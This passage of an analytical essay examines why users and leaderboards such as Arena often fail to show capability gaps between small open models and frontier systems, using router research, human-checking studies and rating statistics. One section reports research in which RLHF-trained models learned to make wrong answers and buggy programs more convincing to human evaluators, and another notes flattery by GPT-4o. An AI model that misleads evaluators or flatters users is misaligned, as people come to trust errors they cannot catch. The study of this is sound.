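But the chat scores are a poor test of the prediction because they are not success rates. GPT-5 scored 82%, but it is very unlikely to have failed at 18% of ordinary chat requests, and GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 89%, is unlikely to be the better model. For open-ended requests, the judge had to weigh conciseness and creativity as well as correctness, so it probably often preferred one good answer to another. A small model that scored 77% may therefore have a true success rate much closer to 100%.

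Coverage also varied by field, but less than it varied between chat and reasoning within the same field. These figures again count a request as handled if any local model succeeded:

| Field | Chat prompts handled (%) | Reasoning questions handled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Education and library work | 97 | 80 |
| Computing and mathematics | 99.5 | 67 |
| Life, physical and social science | 99 | 61 |
| Arts, design and media | 99 | 53 |
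| Architecture and engineering | 99 | 41 |

An engineer who asks chatbots everyday engineering questions would have little reason to think small models are weak at engineering. Some of the contrast between the chat and reasoning results arises because chat is scored more leniently. The reasoning figures are also less certain than they look, because the breakdown by field gives 63% coverage of NaturalReasoning overall, while the paper's main chart gives 88%.

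The overall figure depends on the mix of requests, and the researchers chose to make the collection about half chat and half reasoning. Based on the breakdown by field, someone who sent only chat prompts would find 98% of them handled, compared with 63% for someone who sent only reasoning questions.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), a smaller study, tested newer models than the 2025 ones in *Intelligence per Watt*. It covered a single everyday application, using the five jobs that a working home-automation system gives to a language model. Gemma4 26B, a small open model, averaged 90.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, averaged 89.6%. Gemma was better at directing requests to the right part of the system, and Haiku was better at writing code, the only job that separated local models from commercial ones. On one kind of program, Gemma and Haiku both scored 33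 while the larger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100, a difference that a household would never see if it only switched lights on and off.

### Sending each request to the right model

Some companies have a financial reason to find out which requests are easy. A *router* is software that reads each request and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. If most requests are easy, a good router can save a lot of money without making the answers noticeably worse.

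Research on routers has directly tested the claim that models differ most on moderately hard requests. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) ran 26 models on queries from 17 benchmarks and measured each query's difficulty by the share of models that failed it. They then compared GPT-OSS-20B, one of the single-card models discussed above, at its lowest reasoning setting with the frontier system Claude Opus 5 at a high setting. Opus 5's lead was largest on moderately hard queries and shrank as queries became easier or harder, as the Rasch model predicts.

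The same pattern affects which queries a router should send to the expensive model. Wang and colleagues found that if it can send only a fifth of them, sending the second-hardest fifth gives an accuracy 6.3 percentage points higher than sending the hardest fifth, because both models fail many of the hardest queries.

They also tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations. None did better than choosing at random between two well-selected models at the same overall cost, and the worst was more than ten percentage points less accurate. The routers hardly responded to difficulty. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association between a query's difficulty and the ability of the chosen model never exceeded 0.20. Difficulty may still be recognisable, because developers usually judge routers by accuracy for a given cost, and Wang and colleagues show that this standard gives routers little reward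 for recognising the hardest queries.

Research prototypes of routers have trouble too. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave routers a choice of twenty models with about 7 billion parameters each. On the 12% of queries that at most three of the models could answer, two of the leading routers got a correct answer only about a quarter of the time.

One response is to predict the gap between the models instead of the difficulty of the request. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a translation router that estimates how much a large model would improve on a small model's translation. This improvement is the bracketed term in the weighted sum. A person choosing between a small open model and a frontier system needs the same estimate but usually has much less data to base it on.

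### Requests that only look hard

An obvious weakness of the seven Arena criteria is that they describe the request and not what happens when a model tries to answer it. In the published examples, a request to solve the Gaussian integral step by step scores six, although this is a standard textbook exercise and the solution must appear many times in any model's training data. The request for ten sentences ending in "apple" scores only three, but a language model writes one word at a time, so it has to steer each sentence towards an ending it hasn't yet written.

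Better evidence comes from comparing human and machine difficulty on the same problems. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to eight open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on one graphics card. The share of models that failed a problem correlated with human difficulty ratings at 0.35 on one set of problems and 0.54 on another. The relationship is real but loose, in line with the weak correlations Kordi and colleagues found on most of their benchmarks.

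Using a language model to grade difficulty adds another source of error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at judging what students find hard, and tended instead to agree with one another.

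The Arena labels still partly track difficulty, since the small model Llama 3 8B dropped sharply in the rankings when only votes on hard prompts counted. But the 20% of prompts labeled hard isn't the share of requests on which models differ, because some of those prompts are easy for every current model and some of the other 80% are difficult for some models.

Bao and colleagues found that a more reliable sign of difficulty is whether a model's answer changes when the question is reworded. In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly solved a problem that three-quarters of the models failed. The researchers then gave it the same problem in seven other forms, including a dialogue, a different layout and a Chinese translation. The model was right twice, gave the same wrong answer three times and gave no usable answer twice. A user who asked only once, in the original wording, would have seen a correct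 answer and had no reason to suspect that the problem was hard for this model.

Retrying can hide a gap in a similar way. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out that a task's difficulty depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. On the moderate item in the first table, the stronger model succeeds 95% of the time and the weaker one 57%. With three independent attempts each, the stronger model succeeds at least once 99.99% of the time and the weaker one 92%, so the gap falls from 38 points to 8. Someone who clicks "regenerate" until the answer looks right is in effect asking easier questions, provided they can recognise a right answer.

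### Agents and longer tasks

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only replying, are leading some people to make requests hard enough to show differences between models. So far, only a small minority of individual users use AI this way.

The best data come from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35% to 70%, and the share who sent at least one of eight hours or more rose from 2% to 26%. Mozilla's estimate, quoted earlier, is that leading open models start to fall behind closed ones on tasks of about eight hours. Small models probably fall behind sooner.

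Fewer than 1% of individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the four weeks before the count in June 2026. If a quarter of those send a day-long task, fewer than three individual users in a thousand do so. Among users with business accounts, 17% had used Codex, as had nearly all of OpenAI's staff. Codex use had grown more than fivefold in five months, so the figures for individuals may already be well out of date. They also leave out rival products.

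A language model guessed the task lengths from the text of the requests, so they too measure apparent difficulty. A user who delegates one day-long task a month also counts the same as one who delegates one every morning.

A simpler reason to expect agents to expose differences is that a long task can fail at any step. Suppose a job has 50 very easy steps, and the stronger model gets each one right 99.9% of the time and the weaker one 98.6%. Almost nobody would notice the difference on a single step. But if every step has to succeed, the stronger model completes the whole job about 95% of the time and the weaker one about 50%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true gap will often be smaller. However, a model that is also better at checking its work will gain more from being able to make repairs.

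Long tasks can also be too hard to show how models differ. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried several open-weight models on GAIA, a set of 165 research and tool-use tasks. Qwen3-30B, which fits on one GPU, solved 9%, and the best large open model they tried solved 16%. Both scores are so low that much of any difference in ability would stay hidden. Newer models score higher on such tasks, which should make the tasks better at distinguishing between models.

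The growth of agents may make ordinary chat a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from chat. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that among business customers, writing is the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and operating computer systems make up nearly 75% of messages to agents. If the hard requests go to agents, the ones left in chat are easier on average, and people who judge models by chatting with them will see less of the capability gap.

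## What a user can see in a single answer

The earlier estimates of 9 and 400 prompts assumed that the user checks every answer and notices every failure. Real users miss some wrong answers and object to some right ones. Suppose a user notices a share s of a model's wrong answers and wrongly objects to a share f of its right ones. If the model succeeds with probability P, the user accepts this share of its answers:

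P(1 − f) + (1 − P)(1 − s) = (1 − s) + P(s − f).

Subtracting the weaker model's figure from the stronger model's leaves

visible gap = (P₁ − P₂)(s − f).

A user who notices every error (s = 100%) and never objects to a right answer (f = 0) sees the whole gap between the models. A user who is equally likely to accept right and wrong answers sees none of it, however large it is. If a user notices 40% of errors and objects to 10% of right answers, s − f is 30 points, so they see only 0.4 points of the 1.3-point gap on very easy requests and 17 points of the 58-point gap on the midway item.

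The effects of easy requests and unnoticed errors therefore multiply, so the two are not really rival explanations. In this example, moving from the midway item to very easy requests shrinks the gap about 45-fold, while imperfect checking shrinks it about threefold.

When requests are easy, mistaken objections also obscure the gap more than missed errors do. The weaker model is wrong only 1.4% of the time on the very easy item, so if a user objects to 10% of right answers, nearly all of their objections will be mistaken. If objections to the two models are independent, this user will object to exactly one of the two answers on about 18% of requests, and the answer they accept will be the stronger model's only 51% of the time. A user who never objected to a right answer, and still noticed 40% of errors, would object to exactly one answer on only 0.6% of requests, but the answer they accepted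 would be the stronger model's 93% of the time.

### How well people check answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both kinds of mistake on problems that were too hard for most of the people judging them. They recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each of them eight answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from the large open model DeepSeek R1, and half were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Different groups saw different material alongside the answer:

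| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | s − f (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| An explanation in favour | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66 | 51 | 15 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75 | 54 | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 21 |

People who saw only the answer would reduce even a 58-point gap to less than 4 points.

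Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the model's reasoning persuades people without informing them. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so by the measure s − f it helped as much as the two-sided arguments did. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so every value of s − f is uncertain by roughly 14 points either way. The ranking of the formats is therefore uncertain, but all five groups were clearly poor at checking answers.

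Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time were right 47% of the time, as were those who couldn't solve it at all, which is no better than chance.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which raised s − f. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

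Sources can also mislead. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and the way an answer cites its sources can hide factual errors from human evaluators. A link probably helps people who open it, but it probably also makes others more likely to trust the answer without checking.

### Tasks that are hard to do but easy to check

Harder requests separate the models better, but people are usually worse at checking the answers. The table below shows how these two effects combine, using the true gaps from the earlier example of two models 460 points apart and invented values of s − f. In one case, checking gets worse as the task gets harder, as it might for questions about obscure history. In the other, s − f stays at 80 points, as it might for a puzzle whose solution anyone can verify.

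| Difficulty | True gap (points) | s − f when checking gets worse | Visible gap when checking gets worse | Visible gap when checking stays easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1.3 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy | 11 | 60 | 7 | 9 |
| Moderate | 38 | 30 | 11 | 30 |
| Midway | 58 | 10 | 6 | 46 |
| Hard | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 7 |

When users get worse at checking answers as tasks get harder, the visible gap never exceeds 11 points, and it is slightly smaller on the midway item than on the easy one. A casual impression is informative only if the task is hard for the weaker model and the result is easy to check.

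*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in models released up to 2023. Participants judged answers in five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science, and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They could tell which questions were hard but still often approved wrong answers to them. They caught errors reliably only on easy sums and on a wide range of anagrams. A long anagram can be hard to solve, but anyone can check whether the proposed word uses the right letters.

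Zhou and colleagues also found that failures had become harder to see. Early models often produced text that obviously didn't answer the question. Models trained to follow instructions more often gave plausible but wrong answers.

Programs can be easy to check if the user runs them. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a voting site where visitors see programs by two anonymous models running and can click through the resulting games or web pages. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. Both versions looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a good gallery when run.

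o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest on BigCodeArena. On Arena, where people mostly vote on text, o3-mini was level with the small open model Gemma 3 27B. BigCodeArena didn't include Gemma, but it included Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which also fits on one consumer graphics card and finished among the weakest of the ten models. We would expect these results if people notice a gap when they run code that they miss when they only read answers, although o3-mini may simply be better at programming than at conversation.

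Some comparisons remain unclear even when users can run the code. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed the site's votes and found that 41% of model pairs were near-ties that would take more than 300 votes to settle, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena. Some of these models may have been close in ability. Voters also care about how a program looks and how readable its code is, so they may prefer the program that works less well.

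### The imitation study of 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT, and many concluded that the models had nearly caught up with it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitations.

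The researchers trained three base models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, to imitate ChatGPT. The training data included about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that the imitations won. If two identical models tied on 40% of prompts and split the rest evenly, each would also score 70%.

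Gudibande and colleagues also used benchmarks to test general knowledge, programming and factual questions about the sort of topics found on Wikipedia. On these, however, models trained to imitate ChatGPT across all kinds of requests did not improve on the base models, and sometimes did worse. On the factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

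The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of that imitation's.

One question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training an AI system by trial and error, and actor-critic methods add a "critic" that estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT and the imitation both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation's was completely wrong. For example, the imitation's answer said that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic. Someone who needed to ask the question would probably find the two explanations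 equally good, because spotting the error requires already knowing how REINFORCE works.

Gudibande and colleagues left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not review them reliably. That was reasonable, since the workers could only read the answers, but it also removed the requests where running the code might have exposed the weaker model.

The crowd workers' ratings rose when the imitation model had a larger base model, and quickly levelled off as the amount of imitation data grew. Benchmark scores followed roughly the same pattern. Apparently the workers could tell a weak imitation from a stronger one, but couldn't see how far the best imitation still was from ChatGPT.

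The study also found that imitating ChatGPT on a narrow enough task could transfer real ability. After training on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27% on the factual test, up from 20%.

Later training made this kind of transfer much more useful. Developers now train small models on long worked solutions from stronger models, a form of *distillation*, and reward them for reaching answers that software can check. Small open models have since become much better at reasoning, so today's copy more than the style of larger ones. However, the earlier comparison of Qwen3.5 27B with GPT-5 suggests that they are still worse at recalling facts and more likely to make them up. The crowd workers of 2023 tended to miss invented facts in well-written answers.

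### When errors become more convincing

The formula assumes that the user is equally good at spotting both models' errors. Training can make one model's errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. They applied it to two models with 7 billion parameters, one answering questions about long texts and one writing programs. Neither became noticeably more accurate, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers:

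| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF (%) | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | judgements of similar answers | 41 | 65 |
| Questions about a text | votes from Chatbot Arena | 47 | 70 |
| Programs | passing two simple tests | 30 | 48 |

Experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test they tried. After RLHF, wrong programs sometimes passed all three to five tests that a programmer wrote. Running code is therefore a good check only if the user tests the cases in which it fails.

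Suppose a user objects to 10% of right answers and notices 59% of the stronger model's errors but only 35% of the weaker model's, as in the table's first row. The visible gap on the midway item is then 9 points. It would be 28 points if the user also noticed 59% of the weaker model's errors.

These were small models from 2023, and their training rewarded approval directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less. Reasoning training also rewards correct answers, so it may do less to make wrong answers convincing. But developers who tune a small model to win votes are rewarding approval, as the experiment did.

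More recent evidence suggests that presentation still matters when people judge much longer work. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from users who submitted their own data and compared full analyses by two anonymous models. Reports with more figures and tables won more often, even after adjusting for which models wrote them and for other features of the report. Extra words made no clear difference once the other features were accounted for.

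In 37 of the comparisons, three AI judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, while each AI judge chose it in at least two-thirds. With so few cases, the users' result is consistent with random choice, and the AI judges had decided which report was more correct. Across all votes, users still clearly preferred some models, with Claude Opus 5 winning 88.5% of its comparisons.

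In a small check with 30 pairs of answers, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five AI judges preferred formatted text to plain prose more strongly than people did. Studies that use AI judges in place of people may therefore overstate how much formatting sways human readers. Public rankings can use statistics to partly correct for a preference for formatting, but someone comparing two answers at home has no such correction.

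### When a capable model seems worse than it is

Users can also underrate the stronger model. Suppose its answers are so curt that a user objects to 15% of its right answers, compared with 10% of the weaker model's, and notices 40% of both models' errors. On very easy requests, where both models are nearly always right, the user accepts 85% of the stronger model's answers and 90% of the weaker one's. A small difference in how people react to the models' style then outweighs the difference in ability.

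In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on easy programming problems from the point of view of several imaginary users. If only one model's program passed the tests, that model won. Otherwise, the judges' preferences decided. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time. It tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its answers like a tutor. For an advanced developer, GPT-5.1 won 91% of the time.

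When the researchers rewrote the problems to include the beginner's situation and preferences, GPT-5.1's share rose from 3% to 77%. A beginner who doesn't ask for an explanation may therefore conclude that the stronger model is worse. In the same test, Gemini 3 Pro and the tiny Gemma 3 4B did about equally well for the beginner on the original problems, but Gemini won 93% of the time on the rewritten ones. In a small human study, people's judgments matched those of the AI judges well on the original problems, but the results were inconclusive on the rewritten ones.

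An unfamiliar tone can have a similar effect. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic compared with GPT-4o. Surge AI, which supplies human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran a blind comparison with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. If the two models were equally popular, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so Surge AI's description of a "clear preference" overstates the evidence.

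The study is useful evidence about personality. Evaluators found GPT-4o warmer and more natural, but marked it down for flattery in 9% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5. In one conversation about unsuccessful dating, GPT-4o mostly offered reassurance, while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator preferred GPT-5's advice, but others wanted GPT-4o's warmth.

The comparison can't show which model is more capable. Surge AI asked for prompts such as venting, casual conversation and sensitive life advice, and left out science and advanced reasoning. Most such prompts have no correct answer to check, so they do little to separate stronger models from weaker ones (in item response theory, they have low discrimination). GPT-5 could have been far better at mathematics and still lost. Both models are closed, so the study is not direct evidence about the gap between small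 open models and frontier systems.

Speed can mislead users too. In DSArena, the analysis that took longer won 69% of completed comparisons, and the top-ranked Claude Opus 5 typically took 14 minutes. But some users stopped a slow model after its rival had finished, and four-fifths of those stops came within the first ten minutes. Some of these users probably missed the better report. BigCodeArena avoids this problem by showing both programs only when both are ready.

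A model may refuse a question because of its developer's safety rules, even if it could answer. If a frontier system declines a chemistry question and a small open model answers it, the user learns that the small model is more permissive, but not which model is better at chemistry. Missing tools more often make the small model look worse. Someone who runs one at home without web search may ask about yesterday's news and get an outdated answer, while a commercial chatbot looks it up. A fair comparison would give both models the same search tool or ask only questions that don't need one.

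## What happens when many impressions are pooled into a ranking

One person's afternoon with two chatbots gives a noisy comparison. Arena, the voting site from the opening example, removes most of the noise by combining millions of comparisons into one ranking. But the ratings still depend on what visitors ask, and a gap that rarely shows in single conversations stays small in the average.

### From votes to ratings

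*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting procedure. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". If undecided, they can keep chatting before they vote. To keep the models anonymous, the site filters out conversations that mention a model or its developer by name. Most comparisons are short, and conversations in the first 240,000 votes averaged 1.3 turns.

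Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. Arena finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so it can use shared opponents to compare two models that have never been matched against each other.

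This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model, with a rival model in place of the exam question. Under the Rasch model, when only one of two models succeeds, the odds that it is the stronger one depend only on the gap in ability. If visitors voted only on such prompts, and always for the model that succeeded, the gap in ratings would equal the gap in ability, however easy the prompts were. But visitors also vote when both answers are good, and those votes narrow the gap in ratings.

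The Bradley–Terry model also has no parameter for the prompt's difficulty. Adding one would be hard because different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes about a published set of Arena votes. Researchers can estimate how hard each benchmark item is because every model gets the same items, whereas an Arena rating averages over whatever prompts visitors submitted.

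### How coin flips shrink a gap

Suppose that on 90% of prompts both models answer well and voters choose at random, and that the stronger model wins 90% of the votes on the rest. Its overall win rate is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%,

which is a lead of 28 rating points. If Arena counted only the prompts that separate the models, the lead would be 382 points. The table shows how the gap depends on the share of such prompts.

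| Prompts that separate the models | Stronger model's overall win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 14 |
| 10% | 54% | 28 |
| 20% | 58% | 56 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 100% | 90% | 382 |

More votes make the estimated lead more precise but don't bring it closer to 382 rating points. With 100 votes, the win rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the weaker model could easily come out ahead. With 10,000 votes, the uncertainty falls to one percentage point, which puts the lead between 21 and 35 rating points. With a million votes, the lead is 28 rating points, give or take less than one.

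This is why pooled votes can reveal a difference that one person misses. Someone who made 30 comparisons between these two models would find the weaker one ahead about a quarter of the time. After 10,000 votes, that would almost never happen. But even a model that won every prompt that separates them would lead by only 35 points, so a reader who sees a 28-point lead may still conclude that the models are nearly equal, when one is far better at the harder tasks.

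The same calculation applies to the two users from the section on everyday requests, who compared models 460 points apart in ability. The models disagreed on 3% of the light chat user's requests and 25% of the programmer's. If each user checked every answer and flipped a coin when the models agreed, the light user's votes would produce a gap of about 10 rating points and the programmer's a gap of about 77.

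Pressing "tie" instead of guessing doesn't help much, because a tie counts as half a win for each model. Leaving ties out would help if visitors pressed "tie" whenever both answers were equally good. Arena publishes a ranking without ties, and the vote counts imply that about a quarter of votes are ties. In mid-November 2026, the gap between first and tenth place was 36 points in that ranking and 29 in the normal one. That is a small increase. Visitors probably still pick a winner on many prompts where both answers are good, though these ten models may also be close in ability.

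Voters may also prefer one good answer to another. If they liked the weaker model's style slightly better and chose it on 55% of the easy prompts, the stronger model would win only 49.5% of all votes, and the weaker one would rank higher.

Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate against Llama 2 70B, a large open model of 2023, varied widely by topic. They took 30 Arena prompts from each topic and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. GPT-4 won 53% of the time on film recommendations, 58% on travel plans, 73% on database queries and 97% on programming games in Python. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, and GPT-4 Turbo may favour a closely related model, but neither problem is likely to explain a range that wide.

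### The Llama 3 results of 2024

In May 2024, the small open model Llama 3 8B had about the same rating on English prompts as the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. When Li and colleagues counted only the English prompts that met at least six of their seven hardness criteria, Llama 3 8B fell sharply in the ranking. But Phi-3, a family of small open models trained for reasoning, rose noticeably on the hard prompts.

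Llama 3 70B, which is too large for one consumer graphics card, also did surprisingly well in the overall ranking. To find out why, Arena studied its contests with five leading closed models. For 1,000 contests against the top three, GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of the seven criteria each prompt met. As the count rose, Llama's win percentage fell from the high 50s to the low 40s. A fall from 57% to 42%, for example, turns a lead of about 50 rating points into a deficit of about 55. If the prompts were spread evenly over the eight possible scores, the win rate at each score would be uncertain by about nine percentage points. The exact shape of the decline is therefore unclear, but the decline is probably real.

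Coin-flip votes alone can't explain these results, because they can raise a weaker model's win rate towards 50% but not above it. Voters must have preferred Llama's answers on easy prompts, possibly because of their friendly tone. Arena counted an answer as excited if it contained an exclamation mark, and had GPT-3.5 rate how positive, friendly and conversational each answer was. Llama scored higher than its rivals on all four traits. The traits were more common in the contests it won than in those it lost, but the difference was fairly small, especially for positivity and friendliness.

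Llama 3 70B may also have been good at creative writing. It won about 60% of the time on open-ended creative prompts, such as a request for the first chapter of a novel. Arena also found that removing duplicate prompts, about 9% of the total, did not significantly change the result, and neither did giving every voter equal weight.

### Prompts from experts

The Hard Prompts category has become less selective. It covered about 20% of prompts in 2024 and about a third in late 2025. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 4.5 million votes in it, or 48% of all votes. The 2024 and 2025 figures count prompts instead of votes, so the three percentages may not be exactly comparable.

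In November 2025 the site, then called LMArena, added a stricter category for prompts that probably came from someone with expert knowledge of a field. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that a language model classifies the prompts, and about 5.5% qualify. To test whether expert prompts separate models better, LMArena compared the gap between the highest and lowest ratings among the top 30 models in each category. It used samples with equal numbers of votes, because fewer votes make ratings noisier, which can widen the gap by chance. The gap was 56 points for all prompts, 66 for hard ones and 84 for expert ones. With these gaps, the top model would beat the thirtieth 58% of the time on all prompts and 62% on expert ones.

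This change is much smaller than the one from 28 to 382 points in the example. The top 30 models are probably close in ability, and many expert prompts are probably still easy for all of them. One published example asks how Kakutani's fixed-point theorem proves that Nash equilibria exist in game theory. Only someone who had studied the subject would ask this, but the answer is in many textbooks. Another asks for a probability on an infinite branching tree, correct to ten decimal places. That prompt may well separate models, but few voters could tell which answer was right.

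The changes are larger for some individual models. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 had overall ratings of 1,460 and 1,465. On expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 105 points, 1,545 to 1,440.

Some small open models rate lower on expert prompts than they do overall, and others rate higher. Google's open Gemma models lost between 33 and 70 points on expert prompts, and 48 on average. A model that lost 48 points would win only 43% of expert comparisons against a model with the same overall rating whose rating didn't change. Alibaba's Qwen3 and QwQ reasoning models gained 20 to 25 points on average. Some of these are large, and others, such as QwQ-32B, fit on a single card. Across all 139 models in the analysis, the typical model that reasons before answering gained 15 points and the typical other model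 lost 9. Whether a model reasons may matter more than its size for how its rating changes on expert prompts.

### Small open models in late 2026

Arena also sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields, the largest of which is software. The table compares several models' positions in the ranking for all prompts (Arena, 2026) and the ranking for software prompts, both as of 22 November. Each ranking had 427 models.

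| Model | Fits on one consumer graphics card | Rank, all prompts | Rank, software prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 84 | 76 |
| GPT-5 (high) | no | 113 | 144 |
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | 211 | 240 |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 215 | 204 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 234 | 219 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | yes | 278 | 256 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | no | 307 | 313 |
| Llama 3 8B | yes | 347 | 351 |

Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini, the pair from the opening example, are still almost level overall. On software prompts, o3-mini ranks 36 places higher. In that part of the overall ranking, 36 places span only about 30 rating points, so o3-mini would win perhaps 54% of software comparisons. That advantage looks much smaller than the 34-point gap between their GPQA Diamond scores.

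Gemma 4 31B doesn't follow this pattern. It ranks above GPT-5 overall, and its lead grows on software prompts. In mid-November, Arena rated it at 1,452 and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,526. Voters choosing between the two would pick the small model's answer about 40% of the time. Gemma 4 may be better than GPT-5 at the programming questions people ask in a chat window, or voters who only read the code may miss errors they would notice if they ran it. We can't tell which from the rankings, because the software category mixes easy and hard questions, and votes don't show whether a program worked.

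### Adjusting for style

Arena now adjusts its main ratings for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the method in 2024. They added four features of each answer to the Bradley–Terry model: its length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the formula is

log odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ × (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B).

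Here the βs are the models' strengths, the Ls are the lengths of their answers, and γ is the effect of length. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer. A 40-word answer counts as far longer than a 20-word one, but a 520-word answer counts as almost the same length as a 500-word one. The computer estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small closed models, fell below most frontier systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the large open model Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Some of the smaller models' apparent strength had come from how they presented their answers.

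The adjustment can also remove too much. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right, so the adjustment attributes some of the effect of correctness to length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledged this problem and hoped to address it with randomised trials. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emotional tone and gave a similar warning.

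Even a perfect adjustment for style would not remove the votes decided by chance. In the earlier example, where voters' taste put the weaker model slightly ahead, the adjustment would restore the stronger model's lead to 28 points at best. The lead could get closer to 382 only if the prompts were harder or votes on the easy ones were excluded.

### Disputes about the ranking

In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Arena favoured a few large developers. They could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score, and one developer had tested 27 versions. According to a passage quoted by Willison, the investigation began after the developers of Aya Expanse, an open-weight model, noticed that Arena was showing it to visitors less often than closed models.

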